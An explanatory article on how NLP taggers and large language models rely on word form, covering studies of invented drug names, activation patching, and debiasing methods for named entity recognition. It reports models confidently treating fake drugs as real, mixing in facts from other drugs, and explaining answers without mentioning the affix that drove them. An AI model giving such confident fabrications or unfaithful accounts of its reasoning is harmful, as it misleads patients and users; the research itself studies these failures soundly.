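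Suppose the training text has 31 words made of letters, a hyphen and a number, and only one is a disease. Based on form alone, the odds are 30 to 1 against *COVID-19* being a disease. If its sentence is ten times as likely around a disease as around anything else, the tagger still gets it wrong, because 10 is less than 30. With ten more diseases of this shape in the training text, the odds against would fall to 30 to 11, or about 2.7 to 1, and the tagger would get it right. Neural taggers do not multiply two separate ratios like this, but BioBERT behaved much like this example when Kim and Kang added their invented names.

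The left side can be estimated before the tagger runs, without any labels in the target domain, by listing the common shapes and endings in the target text and counting the labels each has in the source text. An ending that nearly always has one label in the source is a risk if there is reason to think that the target domain uses it differently. Inconsistent labels are known to lower a tagger's scores, but the errors Kim and Kang report on *MI* and *encephalopathy* show that very consistent labels can also do harm. If a shape does not occur in the source, the tagger has to rely on partial resemblance, as with *Adomite*.

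The right side is small where sentences are short or uninformative. Likely examples are headlines, tables, search queries, and sentences like those Pham and colleagues wrote for their mineral-like names.

The size of the model and the amount of labelled text matter less than the text the model was pretrained on. In Ghaddar and colleagues' test, the larger version of BERT scored the same as the smaller one, and training on a corpus four times the size made no difference. GPT-5 recognised fewer look-alike names than GPT-5-mini. But BioBERT, which was pretrained on biomedical text, did better than BERT on unseen diseases.

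Errors on familiar words are harder to predict because they depend on a change in meaning, which counting word forms in the source text does not reveal. Once some target text has labels, though, a researcher can separately score the seen words whose correct label differs from their usual one in the source. On the *Mahābhārata*, MuRIL and Gemini 3 Flash are four points apart on all seen mentions but 35 points apart on those with an unusual type.

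## Drug names and large language models

Generic drug names follow stricter rules than surnames, which can end like mineral names. The World Health Organization (WHO) gives each new medicinal substance one name for worldwide use, and the names of related drugs share a part that WHO calls a stem. WHO's *The use of stems in the selection of International Nonproprietary Names* (2013) defines hundreds of stems. Names ending in *-cillin* belong to penicillin-type antibiotics, those in *-ciclib* to drugs that block enzymes involved in cell division, and those in *-pidem* to sedatives related to zolpidem. Linguists call the shared part an affix and use *stem* for the rest of the word, as Mo and colleagues do in their study of drug names.

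Two further rules make these names a cleaner test of reliance on form than ordinary words. WHO avoids names that suggest a disease, a part of the body or a treatment, so the rest of the name should reveal little about what the drug does. Manufacturers must also keep the affixes out of brand names, according to WHO's *Guidance on INN*. Medical text therefore links each affix to its class with unusual consistency, and a researcher who invents a name ending in *-cillin* knows which class it suggests.

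The system has exceptions. *Xantocillin* is not a penicillin, and the cancer drug *vinblastine* ends in *-astine*, an affix used for antihistamines. The affix *-azoline* covers both antihistamines and drugs that narrow blood vessels. WHO also continues to revise the list, most recently in its *INN Stem Book Addendum 202602-2024* (2026).

### Real, fake and nonce names

Mo and colleagues started from the American Medical Association's list of 655 affixes, each with an example drug. For every example, they invented two names of similar length. For *ampicillin*, these were *dimicillin*, which attaches the real affix to an invented stem, and *dimiglimto*, which has no real part. They call the three kinds of name real, fake and nonce, respectively. If a model treats *dimicillin* as an antibiotic but not *dimiglimto*, the affix is responsible, because the two names share a stem.

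The experiments covered ten models. Four are larger or commercial: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters). The other six have between four and seven billion parameters: Qwen2.5, two versions of OLMo 3, and three medical models (MedGemma, HuatuoGPT-o1 and Meditron3). The last two are versions of Qwen2.5 with extra medical training.

In the multiple-choice task, the model reads a question such as *What is dimicillin?* and picks one of four options: the definition that matches the affix, the definitions of two unrelated drugs, or "non-existent drug". In the open-ended task, it answers a question a patient might ask, such as whether *dimicillin* is effective for a certain condition. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then judges whether the answer treats the name as a real medicine. Its judgments matched human labels on 92.3% of 300 answers.

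In both tasks, models gave affix-consistent answers more often for fake names than for nonce names. In the multiple-choice task, the effect was stronger in Llama 3.1 and the Gemini models than in the small models, probably because larger models have learned the meanings of more affixes. In the open-ended task, Meditron3 and HuatuoGPT-o1 accepted real, fake and nonce names at similar rates, so their errors have less to do with affixes than with a tendency to treat any string as a drug. The reasoning version of OLMo 3 was the most cautious. Prompting models to reason before answering made them reject more invented names, but also slightly more real ones.

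The affix can even override a familiar word, as when models tended to accept *tablecillin* as a medicine. Mo and colleagues attached each affix to ten invented stems and found that some affixes worked with all ten and others with only some. They describe the consistent affixes as few in the main text but widespread in an appendix, so it is unclear how common they are. Many of the strongest affixes belong to drugs that inhibit a named protein, such as the PARP inhibitors in *-parib*.

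A model that chooses the antibiotic definition for *dimicillin* is not simply wrong. WHO has been adding about 120 to 150 drug names a year, so every model encounters real drugs named after its training, and it cannot tell these from invented ones by name alone. The best answer would be that the ending suggests a penicillin but the drug is unfamiliar.

When the models accepted a fake drug as real in an open-ended answer, they usually expressed no doubt. Doubt appeared in 1.8% of these answers from Gemini 3 Flash, 33.6% from Meditron3 and 27.1% from OLMo 3. For real drugs, the shares were 5.0%, 41.9% and 28.3%. None of the three models hedged more about fake drugs than about real ones, so a reader cannot tell the two apart by how doubtful an answer sounds.

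### Separating the affix from the stem

The tests with fake names show that an affix can produce an answer by itself. They do not show how much the affix contributes when a model answers a question about a real drug. To measure this, Mo and colleagues swapped the stem and the affix independently. They did this for 653 real drugs, having dropped two with irregular names. Each drug gives four kinds of name:

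- RR, the real drug: *ampicillin*
- NR, a nonce stem with the real affix: *dimicillin*
- RN, the real stem with a nonce affix, such as *ampiglimto*
- NN, both parts nonce: *dimiglimto*

For each name, let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct definition among the four options, or to "yes" rather than "no" in the open-ended task. The total signal is the difference that the real name makes, $T_i = p_{RR}^{(i)} - p_{NN}^{(i)}$, where $i$ numbers ten different sets of invented parts. The three scores divide this signal:

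$$\text{Affix} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_{NR}^{(i)} - p_{NN}^{(i)}}{T_i}, \qquad \text{Stem} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_{RN}^{(i)} - p_{NN}^{(i)}}{T_i},$$

$$\text{Holistic} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_{RR}^{(i)} - p_{NR}^{(i)} - p_{RN}^{(i)} + p_{NN}^{(i)}}{T_i}.$$

The holistic score measures what the model gets only from the two real parts together. The three numerators add up to $T_i$, so the three scores sum to 1.

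With invented probabilities, the scores for three different models might look like this:

| | The affix is enough | Only the full name works | Either part is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ampicillin* (RR) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| *dimicillin* (NR) | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| *ampiglimto* (RN) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| *dimiglimto* (NN) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Affix score | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Stem score | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
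| Holistic score | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.80 |

In the left-hand column, the affix score is (0.74 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.80, and the holistic score is (0.90 − 0.74 − 0.18 + 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.10. The holistic score is negative in the right-hand column because each part alone recovers most of the signal, so the parts together add less than the sum of their separate effects.

A drug counts as affix-dependent, stem-dependent or holistic if the corresponding score is at least 0.1 above the next highest, and as mixed otherwise. If the mean total signal over the ten sets, minus one standard deviation, is not above 0.1, the drug goes into a separate no-signal group. Changing these thresholds reclassified some borderline drugs but left the overall pattern the same.

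A high affix score shows that the affix is sufficient for the answer, but the model may also know other things about the drug. A model that has memorised a textbook chapter on ampicillin and also knows that *-cillin* marks a penicillin will pick the right definition for *dimicillin*, and the test will classify ampicillin as affix-dependent. The multiple-choice task makes this likely, because answering requires little more than knowing the drug's class, which the affix indicates.

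### How many drugs depend on their affix

Mo and colleagues calculated the scores for three open models, since the method needs probabilities that most commercial models do not reveal. The table gives the number of drugs in each group, out of 653:

| Model | Task | Affix | Holistic | Stem | Mixed | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | Multiple choice | 120 | 115 | 11 | 23 | 384 |
| OLMo 3 | Open-ended | 80 | 172 | 34 | 33 | 334 |
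| Qwen2.5 | Multiple choice | 206 | 157 | 9 | 31 | 250 |
| Qwen2.5 | Open-ended | 110 | 187 | 60 | 38 | 258 |
| Meditron3 | Multiple choice | 204 | 152 | 9 | 46 | 242 |
| Meditron3 | Open-ended | 39 | 97 | 23 | 20 | 474 |

Affix-dependent drugs make up 6% to 32% of the total. Among drugs that produced a signal, they make up about half in the multiple-choice task and about a quarter in the open-ended one. The drop fits the questions, because a drug's class does not determine whether it treats a particular illness.

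The no-signal group is the largest in all six rows. *When a model reads a drug's class from its name—not its knowledge* (2026), from Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, treats these drugs as ones the model shows no real sign of knowing. The multiple-choice results support this. For its no-signal drugs, OLMo 3 ranked the correct definition first about 24% of the time, no better than guessing among four options. The open-ended results allow another reading. Meditron3 has 474 no-signal drugs there because it says "yes" to almost any name, real or invented, so the real name doesn't change its answer.

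Medical training did not reduce reliance on affixes. In the multiple-choice task, 204 drugs were affix-dependent for Meditron3 and 206 for its parent, Qwen2.5. The models differ most clearly in the open-ended task, where Meditron3 accepts far more nonsense.

The models were often right about affix-dependent drugs, choosing the correct definition for 74% to 85% of them in the multiple-choice task, compared with 76% to 89% of holistic ones. The gap was wider in the open-ended task, at 11 percentage points for OLMo 3, 3 for Qwen2.5 and 17 for Meditron3. In that task, an answer counted as correct if the model treated a real drug as real, regardless of the medical advice it gave.

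Because OLMo's training text is public, Mo and colleagues could count how often each drug name occurs in it. Of the 653 names, 37 never occur and 28 occur at least a million times. In the multiple-choice task, rarer drugs had higher affix scores, with a rank correlation of −0.21 between score and frequency. Correcting for how confidently the model recognised the real name strengthened the correlation slightly, to −0.26. Common drugs had higher holistic scores in both tasks.

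The link between rarity and affix reliance is real but weak. A correlation of −0.21 leaves most of the variation unexplained, and in the open-ended task it was −0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. The calculation leaves out the no-signal drugs, which probably include many of the rarest names. Ai2 presents the link as a general finding, although it holds for only one of the two tasks.

How the tokenizer splits a drug's name seems to matter little. Mo and colleagues compared each drug's affix score with how far the tokenizer's split departed from the boundary between stem and affix, and found no reliable relation in any of the six combinations of model and task.

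### What the models say about their answers

The models rarely mentioned the affix when explaining a choice. Mo and colleagues took 70 affix-dependent drugs and a fake counterpart of each, and asked the three models to explain their multiple-choice answers. Two people then checked, without seeing each other's labels, whether the explanation referred to the affix:

| Model | Real names: chose the definition | Of these, mentioned the affix | Fake names: chose the definition | Of these, mentioned the affix |
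|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 56 | 3 | 26 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 | 51 | 3 | 41 | 8 |
| Meditron3 | 65 | 1 | 42 | 2 |

When a model explains an answer about a real drug without mentioning the affix, this is weak evidence that the explanation is misleading, because the model may also have learned about the drug. Fake names give stronger evidence because the affix is the only real information in them. Meditron3 mentioned the affix in 2 of 42 explanations of fake names and gave some other reason in the remaining 40, although its answers could hardly have had any other basis. OLMo 3 mentioned it in almost half of its explanations, so the omission is less universal than Mo and colleagues suggest.

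### Facts that move between related drugs

A model that relies on an affix to identify a drug's class may fill in the details from another member of that class. OLMo 3 did this with *antazoline*, an antihistamine with an affix score of 2.27. A score above 1 means that invented names with the same affix tended to get a higher probability than the real one. When asked whether antazoline treats allergic conjunctivitis, an eye inflammation, OLMo 3 answered that the drug narrows blood vessels and does not address the allergy. That description fits *naphazoline*, which shares the affix. The affix is ambiguous in this case because WHO uses *-azoline* for both kinds of drug.

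OLMo 3 attributed trials and targets of other *-ciclib* cancer drugs to *seliciclib* (affix score 1.43). It also gave seliciclib the code ABT-199, which belongs to venetoclax, a cancer drug of another class, so not every error came from the affix. The model described the right drug for *minocycline* and *zolpidem*, which have high holistic scores, but its zolpidem answer mentioned an extended-release version called *Zolpimistine*, which does not appear to exist.

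These four examples were hand-picked, so they illustrate the error but don't show how common it is. A larger sample covers only invented drugs. Of 70 answers that treated a fictitious drug as real, 31% consisted entirely of claims that annotators could trace to real drugs, and another 47% mixed such claims with fabricated ones. The model often treated the invented name as a synonym for an existing drug. Mo and colleagues did not do the same count for real drugs, where a fact taken from another drug would do the most harm.

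### Where in the network the affix acts

To locate the effect, Mo and colleagues used activation patching, which transfers part of a network's internal state from one run to another. Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models*, describe it as three passes through the model:

1. The model processes a clean prompt, and the researcher saves its internal vectors.
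2. The model processes a corrupted prompt, which lacks the feature under study.
3. The model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces one vector with the saved one from the same layer and position.

If the answer then moves towards the clean one, the transferred vector contained information that the model uses. Repeating the third pass for every layer and position shows where that information is.

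Mo and colleagues used *dimicillin* in the clean prompt and *dimiglimto* in the corrupted one, so patching could restore only the affix. Both names had to split into the same number of tokens for the positions to line up, which left 168 cases covering 56 affixes. In both OLMo 3 and Qwen2.5, patching worked at the last token of the drug name in roughly layers 2 to 10, and at the final position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, in later layers. Restoring a real stem instead of a real affix had a much weaker effect.

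Part of the early effect is expected, because the two names differ only at the end, so patching the end of the name in an early layer largely restores the affix. The timing is more informative. In Meditron3, patching the last piece had its largest effect at layer 4, where it raised the probability of the affix's definition by 0.18. Patching the first piece never raised it by more than 0.01. The last piece therefore seems to collect the affix over the first few layers, much as Kaplan and colleagues found for ordinary words. The model then passes the result to the final position, where the effect peaked at 0.27 in layer 25.

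Patching also gives the scores some independent support. Vectors from the fake name had nearly the same effect as vectors from the real name for affix-dependent drugs, while vectors from the real name had a clearly larger effect for holistic drugs. This pattern follows from the group definitions at the last layer, but the curves for affix-dependent drugs already overlapped in the early and middle layers, which the definitions do not guarantee.

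Mo and colleagues searched each layer of OLMo 3 for a single direction that controls whether the model follows the affix. For fake names not used in the search, they then pushed the vector at the end of the name along this direction. At layer 8, a strong push one way turned 84% of the firmest affix-based answers into "non-existent drug", and a push the other way turned 76% of the firmest rejections into the affix's definition. Pushing along a random direction had almost no effect. Saved versions of OLMo 3 from different stages of training suggest that the model learns what affixes mean before it learns about particular drugs.

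Khwaja and colleagues found drug-class information at a similar depth in two other models, Llama 3.1 8B and the medical model OpenBioLLM-8B. Their questions asked which of two compounds belongs to a class, and they patched the class name, for example from *vasoconstrictor agents* to *bronchoconstrictor agents*. Patching worked in the first ten layers, and its effect was stronger in the middle of the phrase than at the end. Khwaja and colleagues speculate that models form drug classes by a different mechanism from other facts. A simpler explanation is that many of these phrases end in the same word, such as *agents*, so patching the end has less information to restore.

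They also trained simple classifiers to tell opposite classes apart, such as drugs that activate a receptor and drugs that block it. The classifiers were nearly perfect when given the sum of the vectors for the whole phrase, even when those vectors were taken before the model's first layer. This is poor evidence of pharmacological knowledge. Before the first layer, a phrase gives the same sum wherever it occurs, so a classifier can separate two phrases merely because they are spelled differently.

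Llama 3.1 chose the right compound in 90% of these questions, which Khwaja and colleagues take as evidence of substantial knowledge of drug classes. But the questions do not control for affixes, so some of that knowledge may be about the endings of drug names rather than the compounds.

### Brand names and Chinese medicines

Brand names offer a natural experiment because they lack the affix. *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (Gallifant, Chen et al., 2024) replaced generic names with brand names in 726 questions from two medical exams, so that *ibuprofen* might become *Advil*. Physicians checked that the questions still made sense. Accuracy fell by 4% on average, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 dropped from 76.6% to 69.7%. The larger models could match brand names to generic ones with over 97% accuracy, but they did not always use these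 matches when answering the questions.

Replacing a generic drug name with a brand name removes the affix, which could explain part of the fall in accuracy, since *-profen* marks a class of anti-inflammatory drugs and *Advil* does not reveal one. But the swap also replaces a common name with a rarer one and changes the wording of questions that the model may have memorised. Gallifant and colleagues favour memorisation as the explanation, because they found that 99% of the test questions from one exam and 34% from the other overlap with a public pretraining collection. This explanation does not fit their results well, because accuracy fell more on the exam with less overlap.

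A comparison between drugs could separate these explanations. Some generic names, such as *morphine*, are older than the WHO system and have no class affix. If the affix matters, replacing *ibuprofen* should reduce performance more than replacing *morphine*, provided the names are equally common. *When helpfulness backfires* ranks the drugs in this dataset by how often their generic names occur in four pretraining collections, which would help match names by frequency.

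Mo and colleagues studied one naming system and leave open whether their findings extend to others. Traditional Chinese medicines are named differently, often with ordinary words that describe the product. In *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2025) asked eight models for the ingredients of 220 such medicines. Every model got most of them wrong. Some took names literally, although New Snow Tablets contain no snow. When the name included a herb, as in *Compound Danshen Tablets*, models tended to list that herb and add other common herbs. Liquorice is in 55 of the 220 medicines, but one model specialised in Chinese medicine listed it for 153.

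This suggests that models' reliance on names is not limited to WHO's affixes. The evidence is weaker, though, because Li and colleagues did not use invented names as a control or count how many errors resulted from the name. Guessing popular herbs suggests that a model doesn't know the answer, rather than that it relies on the name's form. The models they tested were also small or old, including GPT-3.5.

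### From answering questions to labelling words

Relying on a word's form to identify it as a drug can be right for a named entity tagger and wrong for these models. In *the patient took dimicillin twice a day*, the correct label for *dimicillin* is "drug", whether or not the drug exists, so a tagger can get it right from the ending *-cillin*. A chatbot that relies on the same ending and recommends a dose makes a dangerous mistake. Most of the harm that Mo and colleagues describe comes from claims about a drug, which a tagger does not make.

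An affix becomes a problem for a tagger when words with different labels share it. WHO uses *-ase* for enzymes given as medicines, but biochemists use it for enzymes in general, so a tagger trained on prescriptions could mark every enzyme in a biochemistry paper as a drug. Both antihistamines and drugs that narrow blood vessels can end in *-azoline*, so a tagger that has to distinguish the two cannot label *antazoline* from its ending alone. Brand names don't follow these naming conventions, so a tagger has to recognise them from the sentence or from pretraining.

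The two-by-two design carries over if $p$ becomes the probability that the tagger labels the word correctly in its sentence. The sentence raises this probability for all four names. After *she was prescribed 500 mg of*, a tagger might give "drug" a probability of 0.90 for *dimiglimto* and 0.98 for *ampicillin*. The total signal is then only 0.08, so ampicillin falls into the no-signal group even though the tagger labels it correctly. A researcher would need sentences that fit several labels equally well, and drugs missing from the labelled source text.

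The effect may occur at a different position in BERT-based taggers. All the models in the patching experiments process text from left to right, so information about the whole name can only collect at its last piece or later. A BERT-based tagger that labels a word from its first piece has to move information about the affix back to that piece, and patching could show at which layer it arrives.

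## Reducing the reliance on word form

To make a tagger depend less on word form, a developer can change how much it learns from each labelled word, which names the training text contains, how much information about a name its vector keeps, or which text is labelled. The developer can also pretrain the model further on unlabelled target text, which raised accuracy on unseen Early Modern English words by almost 16 points, or split words at morpheme boundaries, which helps mainly with rare words.

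### Learning less from predictable words

Kim and Kang traced many of BioBERT's errors to words like *encephalopathy*, which always had the same label in the training text. They responded with a debiasing method called bias product, which reduces what a tagger learns from such words. For each word $w$ in the training text, they calculated the share of its occurrences that have label $k$:

$$b^k(w) = \frac{\text{occurrences of } w \text{ with label } k}{\text{occurrences of } w}.$$

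These shares act as a second, very crude tagger that ignores the sentence and never changes. During training, its probabilities multiply those of the real tagger, $p^k$:

$$\hat{p}^k = \frac{p^k\, b^k}{\sum_{k'} p^{k'} b^{k'}}.$$

Training then maximises $\hat{p}$ for the correct label instead of $p$. Once training ends, the tagger works with $p$ alone.

The size of the correction to the correct label's score is $1 - \hat{p}$, where ordinary fine-tuning has $1 - p$. Suppose that there are only two labels and the tagger is undecided between them, so that $p$ is 0.5 for each:

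| Share of the word's occurrences that have the correct label | Ordinary correction | Debiased correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The tagger learns little from a word with its usual label and a lot from a word with an unusual one. Without softening, the formula gives no correction for a word that has only one label in training, which includes every word that occurs once. Kim and Kang avoided this by softening the shares in five of their six best settings.

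For BioBERT, the effects were small but consistent. The table gives recall on the three groups of names, then overall precision and F1, in per cent:

| Labelled text | Training | Memorised | Synonym | New concept | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI diseases | Ordinary | 95.5 | 80.9 | 84.1 | 86.7 | 88.6 |
| NCBI diseases | Debiased | 94.2 | 81.5 | 86.1 | 85.0 | 87.5 |
| BC5CDR diseases | Ordinary | 93.2 | 74.9 | 73.7 | 82.4 | 84.3 |
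| BC5CDR diseases | Debiased | 92.3 | 77.1 | 74.7 | 80.4 | 83.3 |
| BC5CDR chemicals | Ordinary | 97.8 | 82.1 | 87.0 | 92.1 | 92.6 |
| BC5CDR chemicals | Debiased | 97.1 | 82.8 | 88.2 | 91.2 | 92.1 |

On the BC5CDR diseases, these percentages mean that the debiased tagger found about 28 more unseen names and 24 fewer memorised ones, and raised about 110 more false alarms, or roughly four for each additional unseen name. On this data, the method improves overall recall only when more than about a third of the names are unseen. It is worth using when the goal is to find unseen names and someone will check the output, but not for general use.

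It also did little for *COVID-19*, probably because the shares describe individual words and the trouble with *COVID-19* is its shape. Recall rose from 45.7% to 47.3%, much less than it had after Kim and Kang put a few invented names like *IST-5* into the training text. The gains were larger for rare diseases with names made of ordinary words. Recall rose from 71.1% to 90.0% on *precocious puberty* and from 31.0% to 43.8% on *VACTERL association*.

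Jeong and Kang (2021), in *Regularization for Long Named Entity Recognition*, tried to remove the cost. They replaced the word shares with a score for each subword $s$ and label $c$,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(s, c) = \log \frac{P(s, c)}{P(s)\,P(c)},$$

which is high when the two occur together more often than chance would predict. Dividing by $P(c)$ allows for the fact that most words in any text are not names. They also softened the scores for longer names. On NCBI-disease, their version of BioBERT reached 95.7% recall on memorised names, 83.6% on synonyms and 86.5% on new concepts. Kim and Kang's method got 93.9%, 81.1% and 84.1% in the same experiment, and ordinary fine-tuning 95.5%, 80.8% and 83.5%. The loss on memorised names had disappeared, and F1 was slightly higher than with ordinary fine-tuning.

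It is less clear why the method works. Jeong and Kang argue that subwords help because a word missing from the training text, such as *Latent*, still has pieces that occur there. But when they added the subword scores without the other two changes, recall on unseen names fell. Only the three changes together helped consistently, and the method did worse than other taggers on general English text.

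The loss on familiar cases also occurs in tasks other than labeling names. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, applied the same kind of correction to three tasks that compare pairs of sentences. Average accuracy fell from 87.8% to 86.5% on ordinary test data but rose from 50.7% to 61.0% on data where the shortcut fails. Their own method, which mixes the vector of a typical example with that of an exceptional one that has the same label, scored 87.4% on the ordinary data and 67.1% on the data where the shortcut fails. In tagging, this would mean mixing *quickly* with an adverb like *soon*. Their tasks all classify whole texts, so it is unclear whether the method would help with single words.

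### Varying the names in the training text

Name replacement changes the training examples but not the training method. *An Analysis of Simple Data Augmentation for Named Entity Recognition* (2020) describes randomly replacing some of the names in each training sentence with other names of the same type. For example, *headache* might become *neuropathic pain syndrome*, with the labels extended to cover all three words. The tagger then trains on the same sentence with different names, so the surrounding words predict the label more reliably than any one name does.

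Randomly swapping names of the same class can produce nonsense. *Entity-to-Text based Data Augmentation for various Named Entity Recognition Tasks* (2022) gives the example of *EU's German wing* becoming *EU's World War Two wing*, since *German* and *World War Two* both belong to the miscellaneous class. In that paper, plain replacement gained much less than the proposed method, which generates new text around the changed names.

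The replacements can also come from outside the training text. *Data Augmentation for Robust Character Detection in Fantasy Novels* (Amalvy, Labatut and Dufour, 2023) uses a BERT tagger trained on Reuters news to find characters in the first chapters of 17 novels. Earlier work had found that taggers missed names that are also words, such as *Mercy*, and names with apostrophes, such as *Rand al'Thor*. Amalvy and colleagues collected over 22,000 first names and nearly 5,000 surnames from a wiki about *The Elder Scrolls* and used them to build replacement names for the news sentences.

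Recall rose and precision fell. The new tagger found names such as *Gandalf*, *Frodo*, *Weasel* and *Chivalry* more reliably. It had probably not just memorised the wiki's list, because only 12.3% of the name words in the novels appear there in the same form, against 9.6% for the names in the original news text. Greater variety among the training names seems to have made it more likely to label an odd word as a person.

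This tendency also explains most of the new errors. Of the 93 false alarms that appeared only after replacement, 58 were in sentences that don't make the type of name clear, such as *his eyes fell on Elantris again*, where Elantris is a city. Restoring the original balance between types of name did not restore precision. Giving the tagger the surrounding sentences did help. For example, the next sentence in the novel calls Elantris a *great city*. But with every amount of context, the tagger with replaced names had higher recall and lower precision than the one without.

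Replacement needs only a list of names and a short program, so it is a sensible first remedy when the target domain's names look unlike those in the source. Amalvy and colleagues argue that accepting more false alarms to miss fewer characters is worthwhile, because a person can filter out false alarms but cannot easily recover a character the tagger never marked. The same reasoning applies to removing personal information from documents, but not to tasks where each false alarm triggers an expensive action.

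### Limiting how much of a name the vector keeps

A tagger may still memorise the replaced names one by one. Wang, Dou and colleagues (2022), in *MINER*, added a training objective to discourage this. For a sentence $x_1$, such as *Berlin is wonderful in the winter*, they make a copy $x_2$ with the name replaced, here by *Iceland*. Let $z_1$ be the tagger's vector for *Berlin*. The information that $z_1$ holds about its sentence then divides into two parts:

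$$I(x_1; z_1) = I(z_1; x_2) + I(x_1; z_1 \mid x_2).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. The term $I(z_1; x_2)$ covers what the two sentences share, which is the context and any form common to both names, such as a capital letter. The term $I(x_1; z_1 \mid x_2)$ covers what is specific to *Berlin*. Training pushes the vectors for *Berlin* and *Iceland* towards each other, which increases the shared information and reduces the specific information.

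*Mitigating Out-of-Entity Errors in Named Entity Recognition* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) presents S+NER, a tagger that leaves the name's vector unchanged and adds a vector for the whole sentence. Training pulls the sentence vector towards a statement of the correct type, such as *Milan is a location entity*, and away from wrong ones, such as *Milan is a person entity*.

Both groups tested on the same five collections, in which most names are missing from the training text. All the taggers below use the large version of BERT, and the scores are F1:

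| Training | Social media | Biology | Tweets | Reuters, misspelled names | Reuters, replaced names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.8 | 73.8 | 71.6 | 81.8 | 64.4 |
| Name replacement | 52.3 | 75.9 | 73.7 | 81.7 | 69.6 |
| Limit on all information | 51.6 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 83.5 | 70.1 |
| MINER (Wang and colleagues) | 54.5 | 77.0 | 75.3 | 87.1 | 78.0 |
| S+NER (Jiang and colleagues) | 58.3 | 82.7 | 78.0 | 91.0 | 83.5 |

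Limiting all information in the vector, whatever its kind, did not help on the three natural collections. MINER did help there, but it beat plain name replacement by only one to two points. Its large gains are on the two artificial test sets. One of those sets swaps each name for another, which is almost exactly what MINER does in training, so the gain on that set overstates its benefit.

S+NER beat MINER by three to six points on every dataset. The sentence vector alone accounts for less than half of its gain over ordinary training, and the comparison with correct and incorrect statements accounts for most of the rest. All the taggers did worse as the share of unseen names rose, with a sharp drop above 80%. Jiang and colleagues note that the method depends on how well the pretrained model captures the meaning of the sentence, and they expect the model to need further pretraining before it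 is used on specialised text.

Few names in these tests were seen in training, so the scores are weak evidence of how much performance drops on seen names, which Kim and Kang did measure. MINER and S+NER also require changes to the model and its training code. They make the most sense for a name tagger that will be used for a long time on text where new names are common and the surrounding words help classify them.

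### Whether these methods discard useful evidence

One objection to reducing the reliance on word form is that endings and capital letters are good evidence, so a tagger trained to neglect them will do worse wherever they are reliable. Yang and Eisenstein's tagger, for example, did much worse on unseen words without its suffix features.

The side effects of debiasing support the objection. Kim and Kang examined 100 disease names that the ordinary BioBERT had found and the debiased one had missed. In 23 cases, the debiased tagger marked an odd span of text. Fifteen of these spans, such as *Loss of*, were not noun phrases, and three included a comma or bracket. In the other five, the tagger left out a strong cue, for example by marking *Takotsubo* without *syndrome*. The method had weakened *syndrome* as evidence for a disease because the word's label was so predictable.

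MINER should in principle keep useful form, since it preserves whatever the original name and its replacement share. But the replacement is a random name of the same type. If *ibuprofen* replaces *ampicillin*, training treats the ending *-cillin* as particular to one name and suppresses it, although it indicates a drug. Training reliably preserves only form that nearly every name of a type has, such as the capital letter in a person's name. Consistent with this, a light constraint raised Wang and colleagues' scores on tweets, and a heavier one lowered them again.

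Some methods make more use of the sentence without giving up form. S+NER is one, and its advantage over MINER is some evidence that adding context works better than removing form, although the two systems differ in other respects. *Delving Deep into Regularity* (2022) describes a tagger for Chinese names. One part of the tagger uses the typical form of names, which makes its choice of type more precise. Another part hides that form, because too much attention to it can put the boundaries of a name in the wrong place. Ghaddar and colleagues add learned noise to the vectors of names during training, which weakens the signal from the name without removing it.

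The objection is stronger for part-of-speech tagging. The experiments on debiasing, name replacement and limited vectors all concern names, and English suffixes are much more reliable than name patterns. Words like *quickly* and *slowly* are always adverbs, so debiasing would remove almost all of their contribution to training, and with it much of the tagger's evidence that *-ly* marks an adverb. The tagger would then handle a few words like *friendly* better, but it would have more trouble labeling unseen *-ly* words.

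Reducing a tagger's reliance on word form makes sense when the link between form and label changes in the target domain, as with *-less* in the names of fly genes or capitals in lower-case tweets, because the tagger then has to rely on something else. If the link holds, weakening it only makes the tagger worse. A developer can often find out whether it holds by labelling a hundred or so unseen target words and checking how often the source text's usual label for their endings and shapes is right.

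### Labelling text from the target domain

Labelled target text lets a tagger learn the new patterns directly, and the main drawback is the expert time needed to label it. Pizzorno recorded that time for 160 inventories of household and other goods, written in Marseille between 1258 and 1446. Their Latin is full of Occitan words for objects, and the spelling varies. In each of nine rounds, a model labelled about 200 sentences, Pizzorno corrected the labels, and a new model trained on all the sentences corrected so far.

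After 1,804 sentences and 33.2 hours, part-of-speech accuracy across all words rose from 80.1%, for a model trained mainly on Thomas Aquinas, to 97.7%. Pizzorno reports separate results for unseen vocabulary, but on a measure other than tagging. Accuracy on that measure rose from 49.0% to 86.5% for unseen vocabulary, compared with a final 97.3% for seen vocabulary.

They score lemmatisation, which means finding a word's lemma, or dictionary form, and they count a word as unseen when its lemma, rather than its word form, is missing from the training text. *Condam* and *quondam* share a lemma, so if the training text contains only *quondam*, *condam* counts as seen. By the definition used for taggers, *condam* would be unseen.

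The two percentages also describe different sets of lemmas. Of the 316 lemmas in the test set, 68.0% were unseen at the start and 13.3% at the end, so the 49.0% is based on about 215 lemmas and the 86.5% on only 42. Much of the rise probably comes from a word list that Pizzorno compiled for the inventories. The starting model appears not to have had the list, while all the later models did. With the list, overall accuracy on lemmas rose only from 94.8% after the first round to 95.3% after the ninth.

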